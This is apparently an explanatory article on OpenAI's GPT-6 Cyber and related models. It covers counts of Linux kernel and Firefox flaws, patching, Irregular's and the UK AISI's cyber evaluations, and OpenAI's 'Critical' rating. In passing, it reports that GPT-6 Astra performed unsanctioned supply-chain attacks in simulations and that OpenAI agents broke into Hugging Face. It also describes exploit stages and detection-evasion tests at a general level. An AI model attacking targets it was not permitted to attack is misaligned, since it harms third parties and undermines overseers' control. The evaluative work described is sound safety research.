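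In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 privilege-escalation flaws in an unnamed kernel. If that kernel was Linux, any flaws still unfixed in October could be among the 948, so adding the two totals could count them twice.

Maintainers also received 304 critical findings with candidate patches. These could be the most serious part of the 948 successful exploits, in which case they would make up 32% of the total, or they could include flaws from outside that group, since "critical" is a rating of severity and not of whether an exploit worked. Neither figure is a count of repairs.

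### Drafted is not fixed

The system generated patches for the flaws. As Fikar correctly reports, individual maintainers then had to review them and decide whether to include them. Several headlines described the flaws as already fixed. In Fadilpašić's, the model finds and patches nearly 1,000 flaws. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, writes that the experiment "found and fixed" nearly 1,000.

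OpenAI's title is easy to misread, because a thousand patches don't close a thousand paths to root on the day a model writes them. A maintainer has to accept each patch into the main kernel. The developers of Ubuntu, Red Hat and other distributions then have to add it to the versions they support, and an administrator has to install the update and usually restart the machine. Until the university's shared computer is running the patched kernel, its students have as many paths to root as before.

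Other accounts are imprecise about the earlier steps. The summary on Slashdot reads as if the ten new techniques were among the 948 exploited flaws. Another common short version, "found 948 vulnerabilities", understates the run in one way, because the system reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and could exploit 948 of them to gain root.

### The maintainers' side

The kernel's developers were already struggling before OpenAI's run. In September, Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quoted maintainers who were "completely overwhelmed" by AI-found flaws. The count refers to CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, shared a graph of their steep rise that month, as reported in TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026). Against that background, 948 more flaws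 amount to nearly half a release's worth from a single company. (The kernel project gives CVE numbers to many minor bugs, so a typical entry is much less serious than a proven route to root.)

OpenAI reports that maintainers "are moving quickly to patch vulnerabilities". It is unclear how many of the 948 flaws had a merged fix by early December 2026, or how often maintainers used OpenAI's patch unchanged instead of writing their own. The second number would be the best available test of the pipeline's last stage, because a patch, unlike an exploit, has to be judged by the people who maintain the code.

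Kernel maintainers have had mixed experiences with AI-written patches. In November, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still has the final say on what goes into it, credited AI fixes with most of the progress in the latest kernel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. BPF, the part of the kernel that lets users run small programs inside it under tight restrictions, received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. That is a welcome change for maintainers, because a report without a fix leaves all the work to them.

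The same month, a reviewer of the memory management code stepped down over poor AI patches. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes the reviewer as saying, "The amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much". Neither this complaint nor Torvalds' praise was about OpenAI's patches in particular. A working exploit and a human check should put OpenAI's submissions well above the average, but each submission still adds to the reviewers' workload.

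Torvalds thought the pressure might be easing. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) relays a report by The Register that the worst of what it called the "patchpocalypse" might be over. His remark accompanied the second test version of Linux 7.4. That version was also large, though partly because it included code he had left out of the first, which was already a record. One quieter fortnight wouldn't show that the flood had peaked. The number of submissions depends on how many organisations can run a search like OpenAI's, and a great many can afford $1.2 million.

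By December the kernel project had written procedures for this kind of work. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes a batch of 14 documentation changes that Torvalds merged for the fifth test version of Linux 7.4. Much of the batch tidied up six months of smaller edits, so it wasn't a reaction to OpenAI's run, but the resulting rules would affect how anyone reports a thousand flaws.

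A newcomer must first send a single report, with a copy to the security team, and hold back the rest until somebody confirms that it is in good shape. The maintainers expect answers to their questions within seven days and will probably drop a report if the reporter takes longer. Reporters must also send the code that triggers a flaw as plain text, not in an archive or PDF. A company that automates the writing of 948 reports still needs people, or very good agents, to deal with the replies.

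The kernel's rules differ most from custom on secrecy. Researchers traditionally report a serious flaw in private, and everyone keeps quiet until a fix is ready. Under the kernel's rules, reporters must treat any flaw found with AI help as public from the start. They post the fix on the open mailing lists, where automated tests and other developers can check it, and send the report and the code that triggers the flaw privately to the maintainers. The description posted with the fix leaves out how to exploit the flaw. *Нашли дыру в Linux с помощью ИИ — забудьте о секретности* (Antipov, 2026) also highlights this omission.

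The maintainers reason that several researchers tend to find the same AI-discovered flaw within a single day, so secrecy delays the fix without keeping the flaw from attackers. OpenAI's run offers some support for this, because if a third of its flaws were already under public discussion, different people's searches overlap considerably. Others may or may not have known privately about the remaining two-thirds.

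For those, publishing a fix openly helps attackers by showing them which lines of code were wrong, and models like GPT-6 Cyber can turn a known flaw into a working exploit well and cheaply. The danger lasts from the day the fix appears on the list until administrators install it, which for many machines takes weeks. The kernel's developers have decided that this is better than leaving a flaw unfixed while others find it, and they are probably right, given how cheaply flaws can now be found.

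When hardly anyone uses the code, a simpler answer is to remove it. Rudra mentions that Kroah-Hartman removed one old driver, vme_user, from the kernel in response to reports of bugs found by AI.

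## The 81 Firefox vulnerabilities and Mozilla's fixes

OpenAI credits GPT-6 Cyber with finding 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity. Mozilla therefore did part of the assessment, whereas in the Linux run OpenAI's own agents and staff decided which findings were real. According to Bot Mutiny's account of OpenAI's announcement, the model also produced evidence and reproducible tests for the 81 flaws and showed that 30 known problems were more severe than earlier reports had suggested. InternetUA's *Компанія OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI's team also gave Mozilla's engineers proposed fixes.

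If Mozilla hadn't known about any of the 81 vulnerabilities, they were all zero-days, whereas some of the kernel flaws were already being discussed publicly. 凤凰网 points out that earlier AI models had already searched Firefox, so the easiest flaws had presumably already been found. That counts in GPT-6 Cyber's favour, although Firefox's code changes constantly and some of the 81 may be newer than those searches.

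The 30 reassessments have attracted less attention, but they are useful to a team with more bugs than it can fix at once, because developers usually work on the most severe ones first. A bug that seems only to crash a tab can wait for months, until somebody proves that an attacker could use it to take control of the tab.

### What Mozilla means by "high"

Mozilla rates vulnerabilities as critical, high, moderate or low on its published scale. A critical flaw lets an attacker run code and install software on a user's computer during normal browsing. A high-severity flaw lets an attacker steal sensitive data from other sites open in the browser, or tamper with those sites, also during normal browsing. Moderate flaws would be high or critical if they didn't require an uncommon configuration or an unlikely action by the user. Low-severity flaws are minor problems such as small data leaks.

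If a student opens a malicious page while signed in to webmail in another tab, a high-severity flaw might let the page's owner read the student's mail. A critical flaw could let the owner install a program that records everything the student types from then on.

High-severity flaws are common in Firefox. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) counts 167 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159, released on October 27, of which 108 were high severity, 52 moderate, 7 low and none critical. The 81 flaws GPT-6 Cyber found equal three-quarters of the number of high-severity fixes in that unusually large release. That is a lot for one outside organisation to contribute, but it doesn't mean the model found 81 ways to take over a computer.

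### Why an attacker often needs a second flaw

A browser runs code from every website the user visits, so its developers assume that some of the code will be hostile. Firefox handles web pages in separate processes, which are running programs with their own memory, and limits what they can do with a set of restrictions called the sandbox. A page's process can draw text and run scripts, but it can't freely open the user's files or start other programs. To use anything outside the sandbox, it must send a request to a more privileged part of Firefox, which checks the request.

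An attacker therefore usually needs two flaws to take over the whole computer. The first, in the code that handles web pages, lets the attacker control the page's process. The second, a sandbox escape, lets the attacker get past the limits on that process, for example because the privileged part of Firefox mishandles a malformed request.

Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), an advisory dated October 13, gives an idea of which stage OpenAI's findings belong to. The first twenty flaws it lists are all high severity, and six of them are credited to "Amy Burnett of OpenAI". Five are in the parts of Firefox that run JavaScript and WebAssembly, a compact format for programs inside web pages, and the sixth is in the code that lays out text and fonts.

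Three of the six are boundary-checking errors, which can let a program read or write memory beyond the area meant for it. Two are mistakes in the compiler that translates a page's code into machine instructions while the page is running. If the compiler wrongly treats a safety check as unnecessary and leaves it out, a malicious page can do what the check would have prevented. The font flaw is an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it.

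Mozilla doesn't label any of the six as a sandbox escape. It gives that label to four other flaws among the twenty, all of which it found itself. In this small sample, OpenAI's findings look like first-stage flaws. That would be unsurprising, since OpenAI also tests the model on Firefox's JavaScript engine in SEC-Bench Pro. The full set of 81 may still include some sandbox escapes.

Mozilla rates those four sandbox escapes high as well. A JavaScript engine flaw or a sandbox escape does limited damage alone, but an attacker with one of each could achieve what Mozilla would call a critical result. The number of high-severity flaws is therefore a poor guide to danger. Eighty JavaScript engine flaws without a sandbox escape could be less dangerous to a user's files than one engine flaw combined with an escape.

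The second flaw can be outside Firefox. An attacker can sometimes escape the sandbox through a flaw in the operating system's kernel, because the sandbox relies on the operating system to enforce its restrictions. However, the 948 Linux exploits start from an ordinary user's access, and a sandboxed process has less. Many of these exploits would probably fail from inside Firefox because the sandbox blocks the parts of the kernel they use.

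### OpenAI's credits in Mozilla's records

Mozilla's advisories name whoever reported each flaw, so they offer a partial check on OpenAI's figure. Bot Mutiny cites a Crypto Briefing report that Mozilla credited OpenAI in the Firefox 159 advisory (MFSA 2026-118). Mozilla reportedly credited OpenAI with 41 of the advisory's 167 flaws, about a quarter.

| Firefox release | Date in 2026 | Flaws credited to OpenAI |
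|---|---|---|
| 154 | August 18 | at least 2 |
| 158 | October 13 | at least 6 |
| 159 | October 27 | 41, reportedly |
| 159.0.1 | November 3 | 0 |

These credits don't show whether GPT-6 Cyber found the flaws, because they don't name a model. In the first row, Mozilla (2026) credits Burnett with high-severity flaws in Firefox 154, which came out two weeks before OpenAI released even the general GPT-6 Astra. Burnett may have found those flaws with an earlier model or with other tools. The October credits have the same wording.

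Mozilla sometimes names the AI used to find a flaw. Its April 21 advisory for Firefox 150 credits one flaw to seven researchers "using Claude from Anthropic" (Mozilla, 2026). However, OpenAI is the only source linking the October flaws to GPT-6 Cyber. The timing is consistent with its claim, since OpenAI ran the model on the Linux kernel in the same month.

Mozilla's advisories don't yet account for all 81 vulnerabilities, even if GPT-6 Cyber found everything credited to OpenAI in October. They credit OpenAI with 41 flaws in Firefox 159 and six in Firefox 158, which leaves 34 unaccounted for. The gap is larger if some of the 41 were rated only moderate or low. If the 41 had the same mix of severities as all the flaws fixed in Firefox 159, about 27 would be rated high, and 48 of the 81 would be unaccounted for.

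Some of the missing flaws could be among the other fixes in Firefox 158. None is in the next small update, because Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159.0.1* (2026) lists only one flaw, which Mozilla found itself. Firefox 160 is more likely to include them. It came out on November 10, five days after OpenAI announced the 81 vulnerabilities, and fixed 99, according to 窓の杜's *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース* (2026). Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026) describes another security update released a week later.

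It is unclear how many of the 81 remained open in early December. Outsiders can't work it out by subtraction, because the advisories cover only fixed flaws and Mozilla keeps its reports of unfixed ones private. The 30 reassessed problems complicate the count further, since they may be credited to whoever reported them first.

OpenAI's quarter of the Firefox 159 list also depends on how Mozilla counts vulnerabilities. Mozilla used to group the memory-safety flaws its own staff found under a single CVE number, but now publishes a separate advisory for each bug. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla made the change because it expected new rules for the CVE catalogue. Under the old practice, the same bugs would have produced a shorter list, and OpenAI's share would have been larger. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that CVE counts alone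 are an unreliable measure of security, because companies don't have to assign numbers to flaws they discover internally.

### How a report becomes an update

Mozilla tracks bug reports in Bugzilla, which numbers them in order of arrival. OpenAI's six Firefox 158 reports seem to have arrived in batches, since two have numbers that are two apart and the other four fall within twelve consecutive numbers.

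An engineer then has to reproduce the problem, decide how severe it is and find someone who knows that part of the code. Reproducible tests save much of this work, for the same reasons that working exploits help the kernel's maintainers.

Mozilla's engineers had made no known public comment on the quality of OpenAI's reports by early December. The best substitute is Mozilla's severity rating, because a high rating means that its staff accepted the flaw as real and serious. But OpenAI's figure of 81 includes only the reports that got this rating, and the total would help show how much time the engineers spent on the rest. If OpenAI sent 900 reports rather than 90, they spent most of their time on reports that led to something minor or to nothing. The kernel's maintainers have complained about this kind of wasted work.

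OpenAI says Mozilla began landing fixes soon after receiving the reports. Landing a fix means adding it to Firefox's source code, which happens before users receive it. The bug numbers weakly support OpenAI's claim of speed. Firefox 158 also fixed a high-severity flaw reported some 35,000 entries before the first of OpenAI's six, so OpenAI's reports had waited far less time. However, the advisory doesn't include any OpenAI reports that took longer, and the older bug may have been unusually hard to fix.

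Firefox has also had a faster release schedule since September. OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026) describes a two-week cycle. Firefox 160 entered beta testing the day Firefox 159 came out, and its release was planned for November 10. A fix on the ordinary schedule might wait up to two weeks to enter beta and then spend two more weeks there. Mozilla can fix urgent flaws faster, and it released Firefox 159.0.1, with its single security fix, one week after Firefox 159.

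Mozilla also maintains older versions for organisations that don't want new features every fortnight. OpenNET lists updates to two of these, versions 153 and 115, on the same day as Firefox 159. If a flaw OpenAI found is in old code, engineers may have to adapt the fix for each version.

Firefox is open source, so a fix added to its code can point attackers to the flaw, as it can with the kernel. Braun and Kerschbaumer explain that Mozilla therefore restricts access to the bug report until most users have received the update. This hides the description of the problem and the test that triggers it, but the changed lines of code are still public.

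AI models are making that partial secrecy less useful. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can use a Firefox patch to work out how to attack older versions. An attacker who can use a model this way doesn't need GPT-6 Cyber or any skill at finding new flaws.

Linux kernel developers respond to the same problem by treating AI-found flaws as public from the start, while Mozilla keeps the reports private and tries to shorten the wait for the update. Mozilla's approach suits a browser better, because most copies of Firefox update themselves, whereas a Linux server may have to wait for its administrator to install the update.

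### Anthropic's exploit counts

Anthropic had worked on Firefox earlier in 2026, and its best-known figures look easy to compare with OpenAI's. Claude Opus 4.6, then one of Anthropic's general models, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to turn flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits. Mythos Preview, the restricted model Anthropic announced in April, succeeded 181 times.

Anthropic counted 181 successful attempts by Mythos Preview to write an exploit, whereas OpenAI counted 81 vulnerabilities found by GPT-6 Cyber, so the totals don't show which model found more flaws. A model that exploits the same flaw on ten separate attempts adds ten to a count like Anthropic's, so the 181 successes could involve far fewer than 181 flaws.

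The two tests also began at different points. In Anthropic's test, much like ExploitGym, the flaws were already known and the model had to exploit them. GPT-6 Cyber had to find the flaws in Firefox's code. It could add to the 81 without writing an exploit, as long as its evidence persuaded Mozilla that the flaw was real and deserved a high rating. The successful exploits in Anthropic's test were only the first stage of an attack, because they ran against Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox.

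The rise from 2 to 181 is therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits, but it can't show which company's model is better at finding flaws. The closest published figures for OpenAI on exploit writing are GPT-6 Cyber's scores on ExploitGym and on OpenAI's port of ExploitBench, though neither test uses the same flaws as Anthropic's test.

A count of newly found flaws from Anthropic would be more comparable to OpenAI's 81, but the comparison would still depend on when each company searched. Mozilla fixes the flaws that models find, and Braun and Kerschbaumer write that it continues to use frontier models on Firefox. By October, when GPT-6 Cyber was searching Firefox, the browser had already been through many months of these searches and fixes. Ranking the models would require running both on the same version of Firefox with the same budget, and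 having Mozilla rate the results without knowing which model produced them.

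## What outside evaluators found

Irregular, the security company that tested GPT-6 Cyber, designed its FrontierCyber benchmark to compare models fairly, which separate searches of Linux or Firefox can't do. Every model attacks the same versions of real products, with the same starting access and the same goal. On this test GPT-6 Cyber did about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Irregular works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, and OpenAI calls Irregular one of its external testing partners. The results for GPT-6 Cyber appear in OpenAI's own system card, which makes the test less independent than one run by a government. But there is little reason to suspect that the results were skewed in OpenAI's favour. They show that its cheaper general model solved more challenges than GPT-6 Cyber, which a company selling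 the specialised model would be unlikely to want to report.

### How FrontierCyber works

To turn the university's shared computer into a challenge, Irregular could give the model a student's account on a copy of the machine and hide a random string, called a flag, in a folder that only administrators can read. The model would succeed if it reported the string, whether it got in through the backup program or by a route Irregular had never thought of.

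The real challenges described in Irregular's *FrontierCyber* involve phones, routers, databases and widely used software for reading images, video and spreadsheets. The phones are physical devices running real apps. In one challenge, the model controls an app that has no special permissions and must copy a file from the phone's Downloads folder. In another, the model can reach the phone only by sending it a text message, and one model tried to use the message to trigger the phone's voice assistant.

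Some challenges use an old version of a program with a publicly known flaw, so a success doesn't always mean the model discovered a zero-day. Irregular labels these cases separately. It also records partial progress but doesn't count it as a solution. For example, it puts an app with an unusual name on a phone and has the model attack through the browser, which has no legitimate way to see which other apps are installed. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a leak, even if it gets no further.

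Because Irregular doesn't know the route to the flag, it has to estimate how difficult each challenge is before any model tries it. It considers such things as the programming language, how closely other researchers have already examined the code, which defences are on and how many steps an attack would probably take. It then sorts the challenges into four levels. In September, Irregular published the results for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol:

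| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the difficulty labels are a rough guide at best. Irregular acknowledges that a single estimate can be wrong, and its experts compare the estimates with the models' results after each run.

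Irregular leaves a product's normal defences on where the test set-up allows, including logins, sandboxes, the barriers between services and a phone's built-in protections. Its September report describes one exception, a challenge in which Irregular switched off a browser's content sandbox. Astra found a memory flaw in the browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run code inside the affected process. A real attacker would also have needed a sandbox escape, as with the similar flaws in Firefox.

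Astra found other zero-days in the same test. One affected a widely used open-source database, including its latest release, and let anyone who could reach the server over the network act on the machine with the database's permissions. Another let an app on an up-to-date phone change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. Irregular is reporting all of them to the affected companies and projects.

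### A gap of six challenges

GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of 288 FrontierCyber challenges and Astra solved 96, figures that Park took from the system card. That is 31.3% against 33.3%. Treating the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.313 × 0.687 / 288 + 0.333 × 0.667 / 288) ≈ 0.039,

or 3.9 percentage points. The gap of 2.1 points is only about half of that. Two equally skilled models would end up six or more challenges apart roughly 60% of the time, and it would take a gap of about 22 challenges to make chance an unlikely explanation.

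The two models attempted the same challenges, so their results aren't independent, and a smaller gap could be convincing than if the challenges had been different. Only the challenges that one model solved and the other missed are informative. The published totals don't include that breakdown, but they limit what it could be. If Astra solved seven challenges that GPT-6 Cyber missed, and GPT-6 Cyber solved one that Astra missed, a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The gap would pass the usual 5% test only if GPT-6 Cyber solved nothing that Astra missed. That would be surprising, because the same model often succeeds at a hard task on one attempt and fails on the next.

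FrontierCyber is therefore only weak evidence that GPT-6 Cyber loses its advantage on unfamiliar work, and it does not support OpenAI's claim that the model is better than Astra. The 95% confidence interval puts GPT-6 Cyber between about 10 points behind Astra and about 6 points ahead, so the result is consistent with the smaller leads in OpenAI's own tests.

Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges in the September test and Astra solved 86, a gap of almost six standard errors. As in OpenAI's benchmarks, the better general model made far more difference than the security training.

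Astra scored 38% in September and 33% in the later test, although the model hadn't become worse. The benchmark had grown by 62 challenges, and software makers may have fixed some of the flaws that models had used. Irregular therefore compares models only when they attempt the same version of the benchmark at the same time.

Neither GPT-6 Cyber nor Astra solved any of the 15 hardest challenges, which are clearly much harder than the rest. A model with a 39% chance of solving each one, Astra's rate on Hard challenges in September, would fail all 15 less than one time in a thousand. But the result doesn't show that the models can never solve such challenges, because a model with an 18% chance of solving each would still fail all 15 about one time in twenty.

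Neither model beat a fully hardened target either, meaning one with its modern defences switched on and kept up to date. Irregular had reached the same conclusion about Astra in September, but still judged that attackers using Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", many of which are not fully hardened.

### Longer attacks

GPT-6 Cyber did better than Astra on long, multi-step tasks, according to the system card. Irregular tests models on such tasks with its *CyScenarioBench*, a set of scenarios in which the model has to plan an attack, carry out steps that depend on each other and recover when one fails.

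In September, Astra's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. Ten scenarios can reveal a jump of that size, but a modest lead can come from just one or two of them. If GPT-6 Cyber's advantage comes from a set this small, it is only a promising sign for customers who need long tests of a whole system.

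Irregular also gives models 22 narrower tasks, which it calls Atomic Challenges. Astra solved 20 of them at least once. It succeeded on every attempt at the simulated network attacks, where Sol had already scored 94%, and at the tasks on finding and exploiting flaws, where Sol had scored 85%. On the tasks that test avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. A model that has become much better at breaking in is less dangerous to an organisation that watches its network closely if it hasn't also become better at hiding.

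### The UK's simulated network

On December 1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network it had built, in every run they completed. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), also covers GPT-5.6 Sol. All three are general models, and the test did not include GPT-6 Cyber.

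The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote of the Zero Energy network, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute's staff spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, a security company, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier simulated networks, it had no deliberate weak path for the models to find.

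| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired tools when existing ones didn't work. The institute hadn't seen this behaviour in its simulated networks before.

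Three conditions made the test easier than an attack on a real company. One was that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which an ordinary customer would first have to get around. This matters less when applying the result to GPT-6 Cyber, because OpenAI trained that model to accept offensive work from approved customers.

The network also had no active defenders. GPT-6 Astra's median run took almost two days, which would give an alert security team plenty of time to notice and respond. Its unchanged score on Irregular's evasion tasks suggests that a good team might well catch it. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater speed would make that harder, since a 15.4-hour attack could start at five in the afternoon and finish before staff return in the morning.

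Finally, a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls this a head start. Sol probably had the same extra access and still failed every time, so the error probably doesn't fully explain the successes. But it weakens the claim that the models can break into such a network from the intended starting point. Rerunning the test with the error corrected would show whether they can.

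GPT-6.2 Astra beat this network in all twelve runs, which shows it can do so very reliably. Because every run was against the same network, the results are weaker evidence of how many other companies' networks it could beat. The contrast with Sol is still hard to dismiss, and the cost is low enough that an attacker could afford to try many companies even if only a few attempts succeeded.

This result and Irregular's finding that Astra couldn't beat a fully hardened target can both be right. The two teams used different kinds of targets, and "hardened" evidently covers a wide range of difficulty. Many of Irregular's challenges involve one phone, program or service, while a company network has many machines and accounts, and each connection between them is another place for a mistake. An attacker may get through such a network without defeating its best-protected part. The setup error may also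 have removed an obstacle that would have stopped the models.

### Whether governments have tested GPT-6 Cyber

No government test of GPT-6 Cyber was publicly known by early December 2026. The UK's AISI had worked on GPT-6 Astra before its release, but that work covered how the model behaves and how well people can monitor it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on both. AISI's related report, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), describes the model attacking targets it had no permission to attack.

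It is less clear whether US agencies have tested GPT-6 Cyber. In August, OpenAI promised that government agencies would test Astra. Axios reports that federal agencies also had until August 1 to set up a classified process for measuring what the most advanced models can do. Testers could have examined GPT-6 Cyber under that process without publishing anything, so the lack of a public result doesn't show that the model hasn't been tested.

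Zero Energy is still good indirect evidence about GPT-6 Cyber, which is GPT-6 Astra with more security training. GPT-6 Cyber did about as well as Astra on FrontierCyber and better on long tasks, so the extra training is unlikely to have made it much worse at attacking networks. It is unknown whether GPT-6 Cyber would be faster or cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, or could match the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Comparisons with Anthropic's and other companies' models

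The UK institute has tested earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same simulated networks. One, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reports that in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 had the next-highest average, at 16 steps.

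OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish The Last Ones, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Accounts differ on whether it succeeded in two or three of ten attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in six of ten. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

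Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together. Two equally good models would produce a split at least as wide as six to three more than a third of the time. The results were even closer on the institute's narrower tasks, with GPT-5.5 averaging 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6% on the hardest set, Digital Today reports. The institute reasonably concluded that the two models were at a similar level.

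These comparisons stop before GPT-6 Cyber and its base model. The table below gives the published results on the larger tests, with a dash where none is known:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 2 or 3 of 10 | – | – | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | not completed | – | – | 3 of 10 (later version) |
| Zero Energy | – | 11 of 11 | – | – |
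| FrontierCyber, 288 challenges | – | 96 | 90 | – |

GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos Preview have no test in common, so there is no sound basis for saying which is better at hacking. Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy and Mythos Preview's three successes on The Last Ones don't show that OpenAI is far ahead. Zero Energy is the harder network, but nobody has published an attempt on it by a Mythos model. AISI expects to test other companies' leading models in future.

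Irregular has run some of its tests on several companies' models. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts the overall ability of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GLM-5.2 was comparable to the other three on narrow technical tasks but solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, where they did better. No Irregular result for a Mythos model was publicly known by early December.

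Any comparison between Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber would also have to account for the seven months between their announcements. In February, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At that rate, the length would nearly triple in seven months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well ahead of the trend, so progress since then may have been even faster. If GPT-6 Cyber beat Mythos Preview on a common test, much of its lead could come from being the newer model.

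## The "Critical" rating and what it commits OpenAI to

Tests like Irregular's and the UK institute's show what a model can do. OpenAI uses the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework to decide whether those abilities are dangerous enough to need special safeguards. It first published the framework in December 2023, and the framework now covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that improve themselves. Fortune (2026) accurately calls it an internal policy, since OpenAI wrote the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what to do about the results.

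### High and Critical

*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes two conditions, either of which is enough for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. The first is that the model can find zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them, with no human intervention. The second is that it can devise a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

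Suppose somebody tells a model to get next week's exam papers from the university, with no other help. To meet the attack condition, the model would have to work out for itself that the shared computer was a way in, deal with any defences it met, and come back with the papers. To meet the exploit condition, it would have to find flaws and write scripts to exploit them in many well-defended programs, so doing this once for the poorly defended backup program wouldn't be enough.

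The definition of High sounds similar, but a Critical model has broader capabilities and leaves less for a person to do. In December 2025, OpenAI described a High model as one that can develop working remote zero-day exploits for well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Such a model might produce one impressive exploit after an expert has chosen the target and steered it away from dead ends, or help a team of intruders who already have a plan. A Critical model can work without an expert's guidance or an existing plan.

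GPT-5.6 was rated High, and OpenAI judged that it was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. That was an argument for releasing it widely, because defenders would gain more than attackers. OpenAI warned at the time that defenders' advantage might narrow as models got better at attacking. The argument is much weaker for a model that meets either Critical condition.

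### From "cannot rule out" to a rating

OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development, and it published a notice the next day. This was a weaker claim than a rating, but OpenAI immediately paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and encryption of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

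This pause was separate from two others that summer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from graded results, and in cyber tasks that means running code it has written. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had no part in the break-in. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run for longer, as it explained on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted that run on August 28. The possible Critical rating was another reason for caution, but the break-in alone would have been reason enough for the two-week pause.

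The pause on Astra work was also partial. Some training and evaluations met the new requirements and continued, while a significant number of other jobs were still on hold as of August 18. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the more secure environments first.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced "cannot rule out" with a finding that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first notice. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on September 22 with only a High rating, so the name GPT-6 doesn't imply a Critical rating.

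GPT-6 Cyber received its Critical rating on November 5. It is the first of OpenAI's specialised cyber models to be rated Critical, but Astra received that rating at its launch two months earlier, and Riley correctly describes the two ratings as the same. OpenAI could hardly have chosen a lower rating, because GPT-6 Cyber is Astra with more security training. A High rating would have required evidence that the extra training had made the model substantially worse at hacking.

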